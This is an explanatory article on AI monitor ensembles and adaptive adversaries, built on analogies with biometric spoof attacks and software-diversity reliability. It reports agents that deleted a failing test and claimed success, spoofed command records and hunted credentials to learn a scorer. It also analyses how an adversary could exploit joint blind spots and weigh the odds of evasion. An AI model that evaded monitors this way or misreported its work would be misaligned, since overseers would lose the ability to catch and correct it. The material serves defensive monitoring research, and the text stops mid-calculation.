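# Do ensembles of weak monitors resist an adaptive AI adversary?

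## What is a monitor ensemble, and why compare it with a biometric system?

An AI monitor is a program or model that scores how dangerous an AI system's behaviour is and can raise an alarm. Every monitor makes mistakes, so developers often combine the scores or alarms of several monitors into one verdict. This combination is called a monitor ensemble. How well it protects depends a good deal on whether the AI system adapts to the monitors, deliberately or through training, or behaves as it would if unmonitored. An attacker that adapts this way is called an adaptive adversary.

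*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent, a language model that works through tools such as a file editor and a command line. The agent was asked to update a set of software tests. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and declared the conversion complete. Its written reasoning, the text a model produces before acting or answering, mentioned the deletion.

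Suppose three monitors had watched this session. The first reads the agent's actions, including the deletion. The second reads its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The third reads its activations, the numbers the neural network computes as it runs, usually through a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those numbers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) lists the same three kinds of evidence as the basis for overseeing agents at OpenAI.

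The monitors would probably disagree. Engineers routinely delete obsolete tests, so the action alone proves little, while the reasoning reveals the agent's intent. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments on agents with a hidden side task. Access to the reasoning helped when the agent revealed the task in its reasoning but showed no trace of it in its tool calls. More generally, *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform action-only monitors in practical settings. But reasoning can be missing or can misdescribe what the model is doing, and then the actions are the safer evidence. Developers therefore have a reason to use both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, note that language models now commonly review an agent's actions,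 its reasoning, or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes and ends with human responders.

### Scores, thresholds and the false alarm budget

A monitor might score each case from 0 (looks harmless) to 1 (looks dangerous). The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases the monitor flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through when no adversary adapts. A higher threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

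How strict the threshold must be depends on how rare harm is. In 8,600 real coding sessions, Zhang found severe monitor evasion in around 2%, and severe misrepresentation of success at a similar rate. The table shows how a hypothetical monitor with a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate would perform on 10,000 sessions if 2% were harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful sessions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
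| Harmless sessions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Three alarms in four are false, although the monitor correctly classifies 95% of harmless sessions. If harm occurred in one session per thousand instead, the same monitor would produce 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

Somebody has to look into each alarm, and agent records are long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, after agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help review them. Few operators can afford that for a false alarm, so operators set a false alarm budget, a ceiling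 on the false alarm rate, and look for the threshold that catches the most harm without exceeding that ceiling.

A monitor can usually rank unsafe attempts above safe ones and still fail at that threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested an activation monitor on an agent that had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. An attempt in which the agent carried out those instructions scored higher than a safe one about 92% of the time. With the threshold set for a 5% budget, however, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The two results can differ this much because ranking quality averages performance over all thresholds, and no operator would use most of them.

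Gao also shows how the chance of a false alarm grows when a monitor checks one task repeatedly. If each check has false alarm rate *p* and the checks err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% per check, the chance is 40.1% over ten checks and 64.2% over twenty.

### The biometric counterpart

A biometric system decides whether a person is who they claim to be. It stores a template of each authorised user's face, fingerprint, iris or voice. When someone claims an identity, a matcher compares their trait with the stored template and scores the similarity. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) surveys ways to combine several sources of biometric evidence. Score-level fusion merges the matchers' scores, and decision-level fusion merges their yes-or-no decisions, for instance by majority vote.

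Biometric researchers can test attacks directly, which people who study AI monitors mostly cannot do. They can press a fake gelatin finger on a sensor and count how often it opens the door, and they have measured attacks on combined systems since 2009. AI monitoring is a younger field, and the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

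A fake trait shown to a sensor is a spoof, or in the vocabulary of international standards a presentation attack. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, distinguish impostors who use at least one spoof from "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face and fingers and hope for a lucky match. Most of the terms carry over to AI:

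| Biometric system | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Matcher | Monitor |
| High score: the trait fits the claimed person | High score: the behaviour looks dangerous |
| Genuine user | Harmless behaviour |
| Zero-effort impostor | Harmful behaviour that nobody has adapted to the monitors |
| Spoof | Harmful behaviour shaped to look harmless to a monitor |
| The door opens | No alarm |
| The door stays shut | Alarm |
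| False rejection rate | False alarm rate |
| False acceptance rate | Miss rate |
| Spoof false acceptance rate | Miss rate under attack |
| Minimum rule | Any-alarm rule |
| Maximum rule | All-alarm rule |

The miss rate under attack is the share of harmful cases that the ensemble lets through when one or more monitors are spoofed. It has a separate value for each combination of spoofed monitors and each kind of spoof. Three monitors with one kind of spoof each have seven such values.

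Spoofs also differ in quality. Biggio and colleagues model the score of a fake as a mixture:

spoofed score = α × genuine user's score + (1 − α) × impostor's score

Here α is the attack strength. At α = 0 the spoof scores no better than the impostor's own trait, and at α = 1 it scores like the genuine user's. If impostors typically score 0.1 and genuine users 0.9, a spoof of strength 0.5 scores 0.5. For an AI monitor, attack strength measures how far a spoof moves the danger score from its usual value for harmful behavior toward its usual value for harmless behavior. When Biggio and colleagues fitted the model to real spoofs, letting α vary between attempts, the average α ranged from 0.08 for some silicone and alginate fingerprints to 0.91 for one set of face photographs.

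### Rules for combining scores

A fusion rule is a formula that combines several scores into one verdict. The rules swap names between biometrics and monitoring because a high match score means "genuine" and a high danger score means "harmful", so a reader can easily get them backwards.

Suppose a door has a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher, each with a threshold of 0.5, and a visitor scores 0.9 on the face and 0.3 on the fingerprint. Under the minimum rule, the lower score decides, so the door stays shut. Biggio and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to opening the door only if every matcher accepts. Subtracting each score from 1 gives a danger score, which is 0.1 for the face and 0.7 for the fingerprint. The lowest match score becomes the highest danger score, so the minimum rule corresponds to a monitor ensemble that raises an alarm if any monitor's score is above 0.5.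 The maximum rule, which opens the door if any matcher accepts, corresponds to an ensemble that raises an alarm only if every monitor's score is above 0.5.

The next table uses the coding agent again as its example, with invented danger scores of 0.3 for the agent's actions, 0.9 for its reasoning and 0.2 for its activations.

| Fusion rule | Condition for an alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | The highest score exceeds 0.5 | 0.9: alarm |
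| All-alarm | The lowest score exceeds 0.5 | 0.2: no alarm |
| Sum | The scores add up to more than 1.5 | 1.4: no alarm |
| Likelihood-ratio | The scores are more than 5 times likelier for harmful than for harmless behaviour | 10 times: alarm |

The likelihood-ratio rule requires more information than the others, because designers must estimate how often each score occurs in harmful and in harmless sessions. Suppose a reasoning score of 0.9 is 40 times as likely in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, while the two low scores are each half as likely. If the monitors err independently, the combined ratio is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. If 2% of sessions are harmful, a ratio of 10 raises the probability of harm to about 17%. That may justify a closer look, though the session is still probably harmless. Designers also use weighted sums and trained classifiers, which learn from examples how much each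 score should count.

A fair comparison of rules holds the false alarm rate of the whole ensemble fixed. If three independent monitors each have a false alarm rate of 5%, their combined rate under the any-alarm rule is 14.3%. To bring the combined rate down to 5%, the operator has to tighten each monitor to about 1.7%, which makes each one miss more harm.

### Three kinds of adversary

Some AI systems do harm without taking the monitors into account. The agent that deleted the test seems to have been one of these, since it recorded the deletion in its reasoning. The ordinary miss rate applies to such a system, and developers can estimate that rate from recorded harmful sessions.

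An adversary that spoofs some of the monitors makes the evidence on one or more channels look harmless and leaves the other channels unchanged. For example, an agent spoofs only the reasoning monitor if its reasoning reads like routine maintenance while its commands still copy a password file. Most biometric experiments cover this situation. Biggio and colleagues simulate it by replacing the impostor's scores at the attacked matcher and keeping the impostor's ordinary scores everywhere else. Much of the reputation of multibiometric systems for security comes from the intuition that an attacker would have to fake every trait.

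The most demanding adversary optimises against the combined verdict rather than a fixed list of channels. It can use any harmful behaviour that leaves the ensemble's final score below the threshold, whether one monitor is badly wrong about it or several are slightly wrong. To do this, it needs information about the verdict, perhaps from knowing the fusion rule or seeing the outcomes of earlier attempts. It does not need to intend to evade the monitors, because a training process that penalises alarms can favour harmful behaviour that raises none.

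Average miss rates are a poor guide to this last case. Under the any-alarm rule, a harmful behaviour goes undetected only if it falls in the joint blind spot, the set of behaviours that every monitor misses. Suppose 1% of recorded harmful sessions fall there. A system that ignores the monitors would go undetected in about one attempt in a hundred, while one that has learned where the blind spot is, and can do its harm from there, would go undetected nearly every time.

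Real agents have already shown both kinds of adaptive behaviour. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) write that "oversight changes the evidence it relies on" and discuss the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which expected a check on how they had obtained their answers. Some developed ways to make a record of computer commands appear to show other actions, which is a spoof of one channel. Agents also searched for exposed credentials, largely to learn how the scorer worked, which is the kind of information an optimiser needs.

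### Where the comparison is weak

A biometric attacker copies one known target. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), each simulated impostor claims a particular user's identity, and the attacked matcher receives a score taken from that user. An AI policy, which determines the system's action in each situation, may choose among many harmful acts and many moments for them, and no stored template defines what harmless behaviour looks like. Biometric results may therefore understate the attacks a capable policy can find. But a fake finger only has to match, while a harmful act must still cause harm, which limits how innocent the act and its effects can look.

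AI monitors also tend to share evidence. Biggio and colleagues assume that matchers' scores are independent given whether the claimant is genuine, and that an attack on one matcher changes only that matcher's score. This is plausible when one matcher checks a face and another a fingerprint, but an agent's reasoning, actions and activations all come from the same computation. Gao proves that activations hold no information about future harm beyond what an ideal reader could extract from the network's full input, because the network computes them from that input. Actual readers extract less than the ideal, and activation monitors substantially improved detection in two of Gao's four test settings. However, these monitors still draw on the same material, so they fall short of independent evidence.

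A monitor ensemble may more closely resemble what Singh and colleagues call a multi-algorithm system, in which several algorithms examine one sample, such as the ridge details and the texture of a single fingerprint. If an attacker presents a good fake finger, every algorithm examines the same fake. Correlated spoofing refers to attacks that tend to occur or succeed together across channels. It is even more likely when monitors have common origins. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share weaknesses with the agent it watches and with other monitors.

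Finally, Biggio and colleagues treat a biometric system's false rejection rate as fixed under attack, because spoofing doesn't change how genuine users behave. Training a model against monitors, however, can change everything it does, including its harmless work, so a threshold that kept false alarms to 5% before the training may not do so afterwards.

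## How much do several weak monitors gain, and how do shared errors limit it?

Several weak monitors help most when the AI system takes no account of them. Under the any-alarm rule, such a system goes undetected only when every monitor happens to miss the same harmful session. If the monitors err independently, their miss rates multiply. For *n* monitors with miss rates m₁ to mₙ,

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

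False alarms accumulate, as they do when one monitor checks a task repeatedly. With false alarm rates f₁ to fₙ,

false alarm rate of the ensemble = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Three monitors with the error rates of the hypothetical monitor above, 20% for misses and 5% for false alarms, would together miss 0.8% of harmful sessions if their errors were independent and any one alarm were enough to flag a session. On the same 10,000 sessions, they would miss one or two harmful sessions instead of 40, but raise about 1,400 false alarms instead of 490. Requiring all three monitors to raise an alarm would cut false alarms to about one but miss nearly half of the harmful sessions.

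Adding a monitor can therefore increase the total number of errors. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* describes a hypothetical biometric test that accepts one in 1,000 impostors and rejects one in 1,000 genuine users, and a weaker test that makes each error once in 100 trials. In 100,000 trials with impostors and 100,000 with genuine users, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. If users must pass both tests, which is the biometric form of the any-alarm rule, the system makes 1,100 errors, 1,099 of them rejections of genuine users. These totals weight both kinds of error equally, but the owner of a bank vault might prefer the combined system because it admits one impostor instead of 100. An operator with a fixed limit on false alarms cannot accept the extra rejections, and needs to know how much more harm the ensemble catches at the same false alarm rate.

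### What correlation does to the sum rule

A simple statistical model is enough to calculate the sum rule's gain and the effect of shared errors. Each monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for harmless sessions and *d* for harmful ones, so *d* measures how well the monitor separates the two. A monitor with *d* = 1.5 is weak because a threshold of 2.33, which is needed to keep false alarms at 1%, catches only about 20% of harmful sessions.

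Adding the scores of *n* such monitors gives a total that is, on average, *nd* higher for harmful sessions than for harmless ones. If the monitors err independently, their random errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only √*n*. The separation is therefore *nd*/√*n* = *d*√*n*, so four monitors separate harmful from harmless sessions twice as well as one.

Errors cancel less when the monitors tend to make them together. Let *r* be the correlation between the scores of any two monitors, among harmless sessions and likewise among harmful ones. At *r* = 0 the scores vary independently, and at *r* = 1 each monitor merely repeats the others. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*, which makes *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*. The separation becomes

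nd / √(n + n(n − 1)r) = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The next table shows the share of harmful sessions that the sum rule catches when *d* = 1.5 and the false alarm rate is 1%.

| Number of monitors | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 42% | 35% | 28% |
| 4 | 75% | 52% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 69% | 38% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% | 42% |

With independent errors, four weak monitors make a fairly good one. With *r* = 0.5 they catch 33%, and adding more monitors can't raise that above 42%. The expression under the root, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), is the effective number of independent monitors. Four monitors with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so even an unlimited number of these monitors is equivalent to only two independent ones. Real AI models can be close to this ceiling. Kohli (2026)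 found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine language models judging the same items were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that three of the most capable models were equivalent to about 1.4.

The any-alarm rule gains less than the sum rule in this model. To keep the ensemble's false-alarm rate at 1%, the operator must hold each of four independent monitors to about 0.25%. Each then catches roughly 10% of harmful sessions, and together they catch 33%, compared with 75% for the sum rule. The sum rule does better because it can respond to four moderately high scores, none of which would raise an alarm alone. That advantage depends on harm raising every monitor's score by the same amount, as it does in this model. If harm raised one monitor's score by 4.5 and left the other three unchanged, the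 any-alarm rule would catch about 95% and the sum rule 47%.

### Why separately built monitors fail together

The formula for the sum rule takes the correlation *r* as given, and research on software reliability helps explain where such correlation comes from. In the 1980s, engineers of aircraft and nuclear reactors hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would run side by side and vote. If two versions each failed once in a thousand cases, and did so independently, they would fail together only once in a million.

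Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran every program on a million random test cases, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

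Some of these joint failures were easy to explain. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero. The programmers made the same mistakes without copying one another because they found the same parts of the problem hard.

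Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Applied to monitors, it starts from all the monitors that developers might have built for a given task. The difficulty θ(x) of a harmful act *x* is the share of those monitors that would miss it. If two teams build their monitors independently, the chance that both monitors miss *x* is θ(x)². Averaging over all the acts that might occur gives

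joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the estimate that assumes independent failures. Because a variance is never negative, this estimate is too low unless every act is equally difficult, as Eckhardt and Lee prove. So even perfectly independent development does not guarantee independent failures.

For example, assume that 80% of harmful acts are easy to catch, with a 5% chance that a monitor misses them, and 20% are hard, with an 80% chance. The average monitor then misses 20% of harmful acts. If misses were independent, two monitors would both miss 4%, but the true figure is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, nearly all of it from the hard acts. The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average and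 two programs fail together on 0.37%, roughly a hundred times the rate that independence implies.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the reasoning with an emergency cooling system that has two identical pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of this type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, if one monitor misses an act, the act is probably hard. In the example with easy and hard acts, a first miss raises the chance of a second from 20% to 65%. Littlewood also describes the worst case, in which some conditions defeat every pump and all other conditions defeat none, so a second pump is useless. For monitors, those conditions would be a joint blind spot of all possible monitors of the same kind.

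Such a model may misjudge an actual ensemble. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, since their probability varies from one input to another. An overall *r* of 0.2 could mean that monitors have a mild tendency to err together on all acts, or that nearly all of them miss the same few acts. The model also describes the average pair of monitors, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

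### Monitors with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when all the teams draw on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when teams have to use different ones. Monitors built by method A then have one difficulty function, θA, and those built by method B have another, θB. The joint miss rate becomes

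joint miss rate = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the acts that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when the acts that are hard for A tend to be easier for B. For example, half of all harmful acts might show mainly in an agent's commands and half mainly in its written reasoning. An action monitor might miss 5% of the first half and 35% of the second, while a reasoning monitor misses 35% of the first and 5% of the second. Each monitor then misses 20% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both monitors miss the same act only 1.75% of the time, less than half the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all acts.

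Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. They call the second case rather contrived, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They still expect using different methods to help when one working version is enough, as under the any-alarm rule, if the methods are equally reliable on average.

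Because of that proviso, someone who chooses the two best monitoring methods may end up with a worse pair than two inferior methods whose weaknesses differ more. A very different second method can also be so unreliable that using the best method twice would have been better. Littlewood and colleagues note that, with majority voting among three versions, one can even construct cases in which mixing methods makes the system less reliable. More than a decade later, Salako and Strigini (2013) wrote in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that difficult questions remained open about which development practices reduce joint failures most effectively.

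Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried these models over to computer security. They distinguish three ways of making the parts of a system fail differently:

- Separation keeps the parts away from common causes of failure, for instance by isolating the teams that build them. At best it leads to independent failures, and influences that remain shared will usually make the failures positively correlated.
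- Forced diversity makes the parts differ, for instance by requiring different algorithms. Nobody needs to know in advance which failures this will prevent. Negative correlation becomes possible.
- Tailored diversity uses knowledge of each part's weaknesses. Designers make each layer of defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. The ideal is that nothing gets through all of them, although Littlewood and Strigini expect some leakage at every layer.

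Littlewood and Strigini's main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, which resemble AI monitors in that they look for signs of attack, here on a computer network, and raise an alarm. As in Littlewood and Miller's model, the joint miss rate is the product of the two detectors' miss rates plus a covariance. No one can measure a detector's chance of missing each conceivable attack, so Littlewood and Strigini divide attacks into types. If at least one detector is about equally likely to miss any attack within a type, the covariance within that type is close to zero. The designer can then multiply the two miss rates for each type and average the results, weighted by how common each type is.

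The table applies this method to two AI monitors, with invented figures.

| Type of harm | Share of harmful sessions | Action monitor misses | Reasoning monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleting failing tests | 60% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Searching for credentials | 30% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Subtly falsifying results | 10% | 50% | 65% | 32.5% |
| All types | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.9% |

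The overall joint miss rate of 4.9% is close to the 4% that independence predicts, so a developer who saw only the bottom row might be satisfied with the pair. Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that does not assume independence. For each type of attack, the two monitors together cannot miss more than the better one misses alone, which limits the overall joint miss rate here to 12.5%. Littlewood and Strigini criticise evaluations that report only average performance and call for results by category of attack. In this example, the breakdown by category shows that both monitors are weak against falsified results.

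### When the adversary chooses the act

All of these averages depend on how common each act is, and an adaptive adversary can change that. Littlewood and Strigini observe that attackers control the mix of attacks, and that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. An adversary that knew the figures in the table would only falsify results, and would escape the same monitors 32.5% of the time. The figure that matters against such an adversary is the highest joint miss rate of any act it can choose.

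The contrast is sharpest when each monitor either always catches an act or always misses it. Suppose there are 100 possible harmful acts, all equally common in the recorded sessions, and two monitors that each miss ten of them, with only one act missed by both. An act chosen at random escapes both monitors 1% of the time, as independence predicts, since 10% of 10% is 1%. Littlewood and colleagues' formula for two programs whose failures are completely known gives a covariance of zero here. A developer who tested the monitors on recorded sessions could reasonably call them independent, but an adversary that knows which act both monitors miss can commit that act and escape every time.

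Suppose instead that five acts are on both lists. A random act now escapes 5% of the time, so the pair fails to catch a system that ignores the monitors five times as often. The informed adversary does no better than before, because it needs only one act on both lists and so already escaped every time.

If two monitors each miss some acts and their failures are independent, some acts must get past both, because the product of their miss rates is greater than zero. Adding monitors reduces the number of such acts, but an AI agent may have a great many acts to choose from. Out of a million equally common acts, five independent monitors that each miss 10% would all miss the same ten. A sixth would reduce that to one, which is enough for an adversary that knows which act it is.

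To stop the informed adversary, developers have to eliminate the joint blind spot, so that no act gets past every monitor. In the 100-act example, the ten acts that one monitor misses would all have to differ from the ten that the other misses. Their failures would then be negatively correlated, with a covariance of −0.01, and together they would catch every act. Tailored diversity aims for this result, which depends on which acts each monitor misses. Two monitors that each miss 30 of the 100 acts but share no misses would stop an informed adversary, while two that each miss ten and share one would not.

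A shared act is useful to the adversary only if it achieves what the adversary wants, and often it will not. The comparison between one shared act and five leaves this out. If each act has an independent 20% chance of being useful, one shared act gives the adversary a usable way through 20% of the time, and five give it at least one about 67% of the time. A smaller overlap can therefore hinder even a fully informed adversary, but developers would have to know what it wants before they could rely on this.

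### When the adversary has to guess

Few adversaries would know exactly which acts all the monitors miss. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability remains useful against deliberate attacks, partly because the attacker is also uncertain about the system. In the 100-act example, the chance that a single attempt escapes detection depends on what the adversary knows.

| What the adversary knows | One shared act | Five shared acts |
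|---|---:|---:|
| Neither monitor's misses | 1% | 5% |
| The ten acts that one monitor misses | 10% | 50% |
| An act that both monitors miss | 100% | 100% |

The middle row may be the most realistic for an AI agent. For example, if developers built one monitor from the same model as the agent, the agent might predict that monitor's mistakes fairly well but have little information about the other's. It would choose one of the ten acts that the first monitor misses, and its chance of also evading the second would be one in ten or one in two, depending on how much the monitors' misses overlap.

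These chances matter because failure can be costly. An operator who catches a harmful attempt may shut the agent down, retrain it, or restrict what it can do. Let *p* be the chance of escaping. An adversary that weighs gains against losses will make the attempt only if

p × gain from escaping > (1 − p) × loss from being caught

With *p* = 1%, the adversary would try only if its gain were more than 99 times its loss. With *p* = 5%, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the loss. For an adversary that knows one monitor's misses, the required ratio is 9 with one shared act and 1 with five, so in the second case it would try as soon as it had more to gain than to lose. A small overlap can therefore deter an adversary that would get past the monitors if it were fully informed.

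This kind of deterrence works only if the operator investigates alarms and acts on them, and the adversary cares about the consequences. The adversary must also face a penalty the first time it is caught, because otherwise it can keep trying in search of an act that all the monitors miss.

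## Must an attacker fool every monitor?

Under the any-alarm rule, an adversary needs an act that every monitor misses. Biometric researchers have mostly studied systems that combine the scores for different traits into one total, so a very good score on one trait can make up for a poor score on another. An impostor who fakes one trait well may then get in without faking the rest.

### The belief that an impostor must fake everything

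For years, many researchers expected the opposite. Ross, in *An Introduction to Multibiometrics*, lists protection against spoofing as an advantage of combining biometric traits, because faking several traits of one person becomes "increasingly difficult (if not impossible)". Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, traces the wider belief in these systems to the assumption that an intruder has to fake all the traits at once. Akhtar found no theory or experiment behind this assumption, which rested on intuition and on the combined systems' greater accuracy against ordinary impostors, who don't fake any traits.

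An impostor may not have to fake both traits, though faking two is probably harder than faking one. The minimum rule keeps out the earlier visitor, who scores 0.9 on the face and 0.3 on the fingerprint. But if the system adds the scores and opens the door when the total exceeds 1.0, the visitor gets in with 1.2. An impostor with a good photograph of the owner and no fake fingerprint could get in the same way.

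Designers want some of this tolerance. Ross gives the example of a noisy room, where a system that cannot measure a voice properly can rely on the face. But a rule that lets in a genuine user despite one bad score will also let in some impostors who have one good fake.

Even when every matcher must accept, an impostor doesn't have to fake every trait. The impostor can fake one trait and hope that the other matcher accepts them through ordinary error. This rarely works against a fingerprint matcher that accepts one impostor in 1,000, but it works much more often against a weak matcher.

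### Experiments with one faked trait

Researchers began to measure the problem in 2009. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, studied systems that combine several biometric traits when an impostor has successfully faked one of them. In a closely related experiment, described in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) combined a face recogniser with fingerprint software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They created "virtual" users by randomly pairing faces from one collection with fingerprints from another. They set up the fusion rules on forty of these users and tested them on another sixty, then repeated the whole procedure ten times with new pairings.

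Ling and colleagues set the system's threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary impostors would get in. They then simulated a successful face spoof by giving the system a real image of the target's face together with the impostor's own fingerprint. The likelihood-ratio rule let in 42.99% of these impostors, and the weighted sum also let in far more than 0.1%. These two rules had been the most accurate under normal conditions. Two other rules, designed with spoofing in mind, let in fewer than 5%. Ling and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of scores, whether they spoofed the face or the fingerprint.

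Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, also attacked a combination of face and fingerprint. False acceptances rose dramatically when they spoofed either trait. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010), in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, added the iris and examined impostors who fake only some of the three traits. According to Akhtar, false acceptances again rose substantially, and a single fake could be enough to fool even a system with more than two traits.

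Most of these results come from simulations that assume a fake gets the same scores as the genuine trait. That assumption can be too pessimistic, but *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing* (2012) tested actual spoofs and confirmed that an attack on one trait can succeed.

### How good does the fake have to be?

A fake biometric can be far from perfect and still fool a system. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues used scores that NIST had collected from 517 people with two face matchers and one fingerprint matcher, which was run on left and right index fingers. For each person, each matcher gave one genuine score and 516 impostor scores. The researchers paired each face matcher with each finger to make four systems, all of which combined scores with the likelihood-ratio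 rule.

They modelled the scores as normal distributions and set the thresholds to admit 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of ordinary impostors. Then they replaced one matcher's impostor scores with simulated scores for fakes of increasing attack strength. Here, increasing the attack strength moves the standard deviation of the fake scores, as well as their average, towards that of the genuine user's scores.

One system, with the threshold at 1%, accepted a simulated impostor more than 50% of the time once the fake fingerprint's strength exceeded about 0.15. The impostor used their own face, and the fingerprint still scored much more like an impostor's than like the owner's. In all four systems, acceptance rose steeply as fake fingerprints got stronger. It rose more gradually with fake faces, but strong enough ones pushed it above 10% in every system.

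Akhtar and colleagues used the same scores to set up and test each system, so a mismatch between training and test data cannot explain the result. When the score distributions are known exactly, the likelihood-ratio rule rejects the fewest genuine users possible for any given rate of false acceptances. That guarantee holds only for the kinds of users whose scores were used to build the rule. The rule modeled impostors as people who fake nothing, and a fake fingerprint produces scores that such people rarely get.

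A simplified calculation shows how such a weak fake can succeed. Suppose one very accurate matcher dominates the verdict, its scores have a standard deviation of 1 for both genuine users and impostors, and genuine users score 15.5 points higher on average. A threshold that admits 1% of impostors is 2.33 points above the average impostor. Fakes of strength 0.15 score on average 0.15 × 15.5 = 2.33 points above the average impostor, so half of them get in. They succeed despite scoring on average more than 13 points below the average genuine user, because the threshold is so close to the impostors' scores.

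An operator of AI monitors who works with a false alarm budget sets the threshold relative to the harmless scores instead. If 1% of harmless sessions may raise an alarm, the threshold lies 2.33 points above the average harmless score. With a separation of 15.5, harmful behaviour would then need an attack strength of 0.85 to escape half the time, so the figure of 0.15 shouldn't be applied to AI monitoring unchanged. But against a weak monitor with a separation of 3, a strength of only 0.22 is enough for harmful behaviour to escape half the time.

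### Which monitor the attacker fools

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and fingerprints to the accuracy of the matchers. The face scores of genuine users and impostors overlapped more than their fingerprint scores did. The accurate fingerprint matcher could still catch an impostor who faked the face, but only the less accurate face matcher was left to catch one who faked the fingerprint. The researchers add that attack strengths are not comparable across traits, so their curves don't show whether a face or a fingerprint is easier to fake well enough.

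The same effect appears with two AI monitors whose scores follow the normal model from the previous section. The strong monitor separates harmful from harmless sessions by 3 standard deviations and the weak one by 1, and they err independently. In this model, the likelihood-ratio rule amounts to a weighted sum in which each monitor's weight equals its separation:

total = 3 × strong monitor's score + 1 × weak monitor's score

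Harmless sessions have an average total of 0, and harmful ones an average of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The standard deviation of the total is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, so a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.33 × 3.16 = 7.36.

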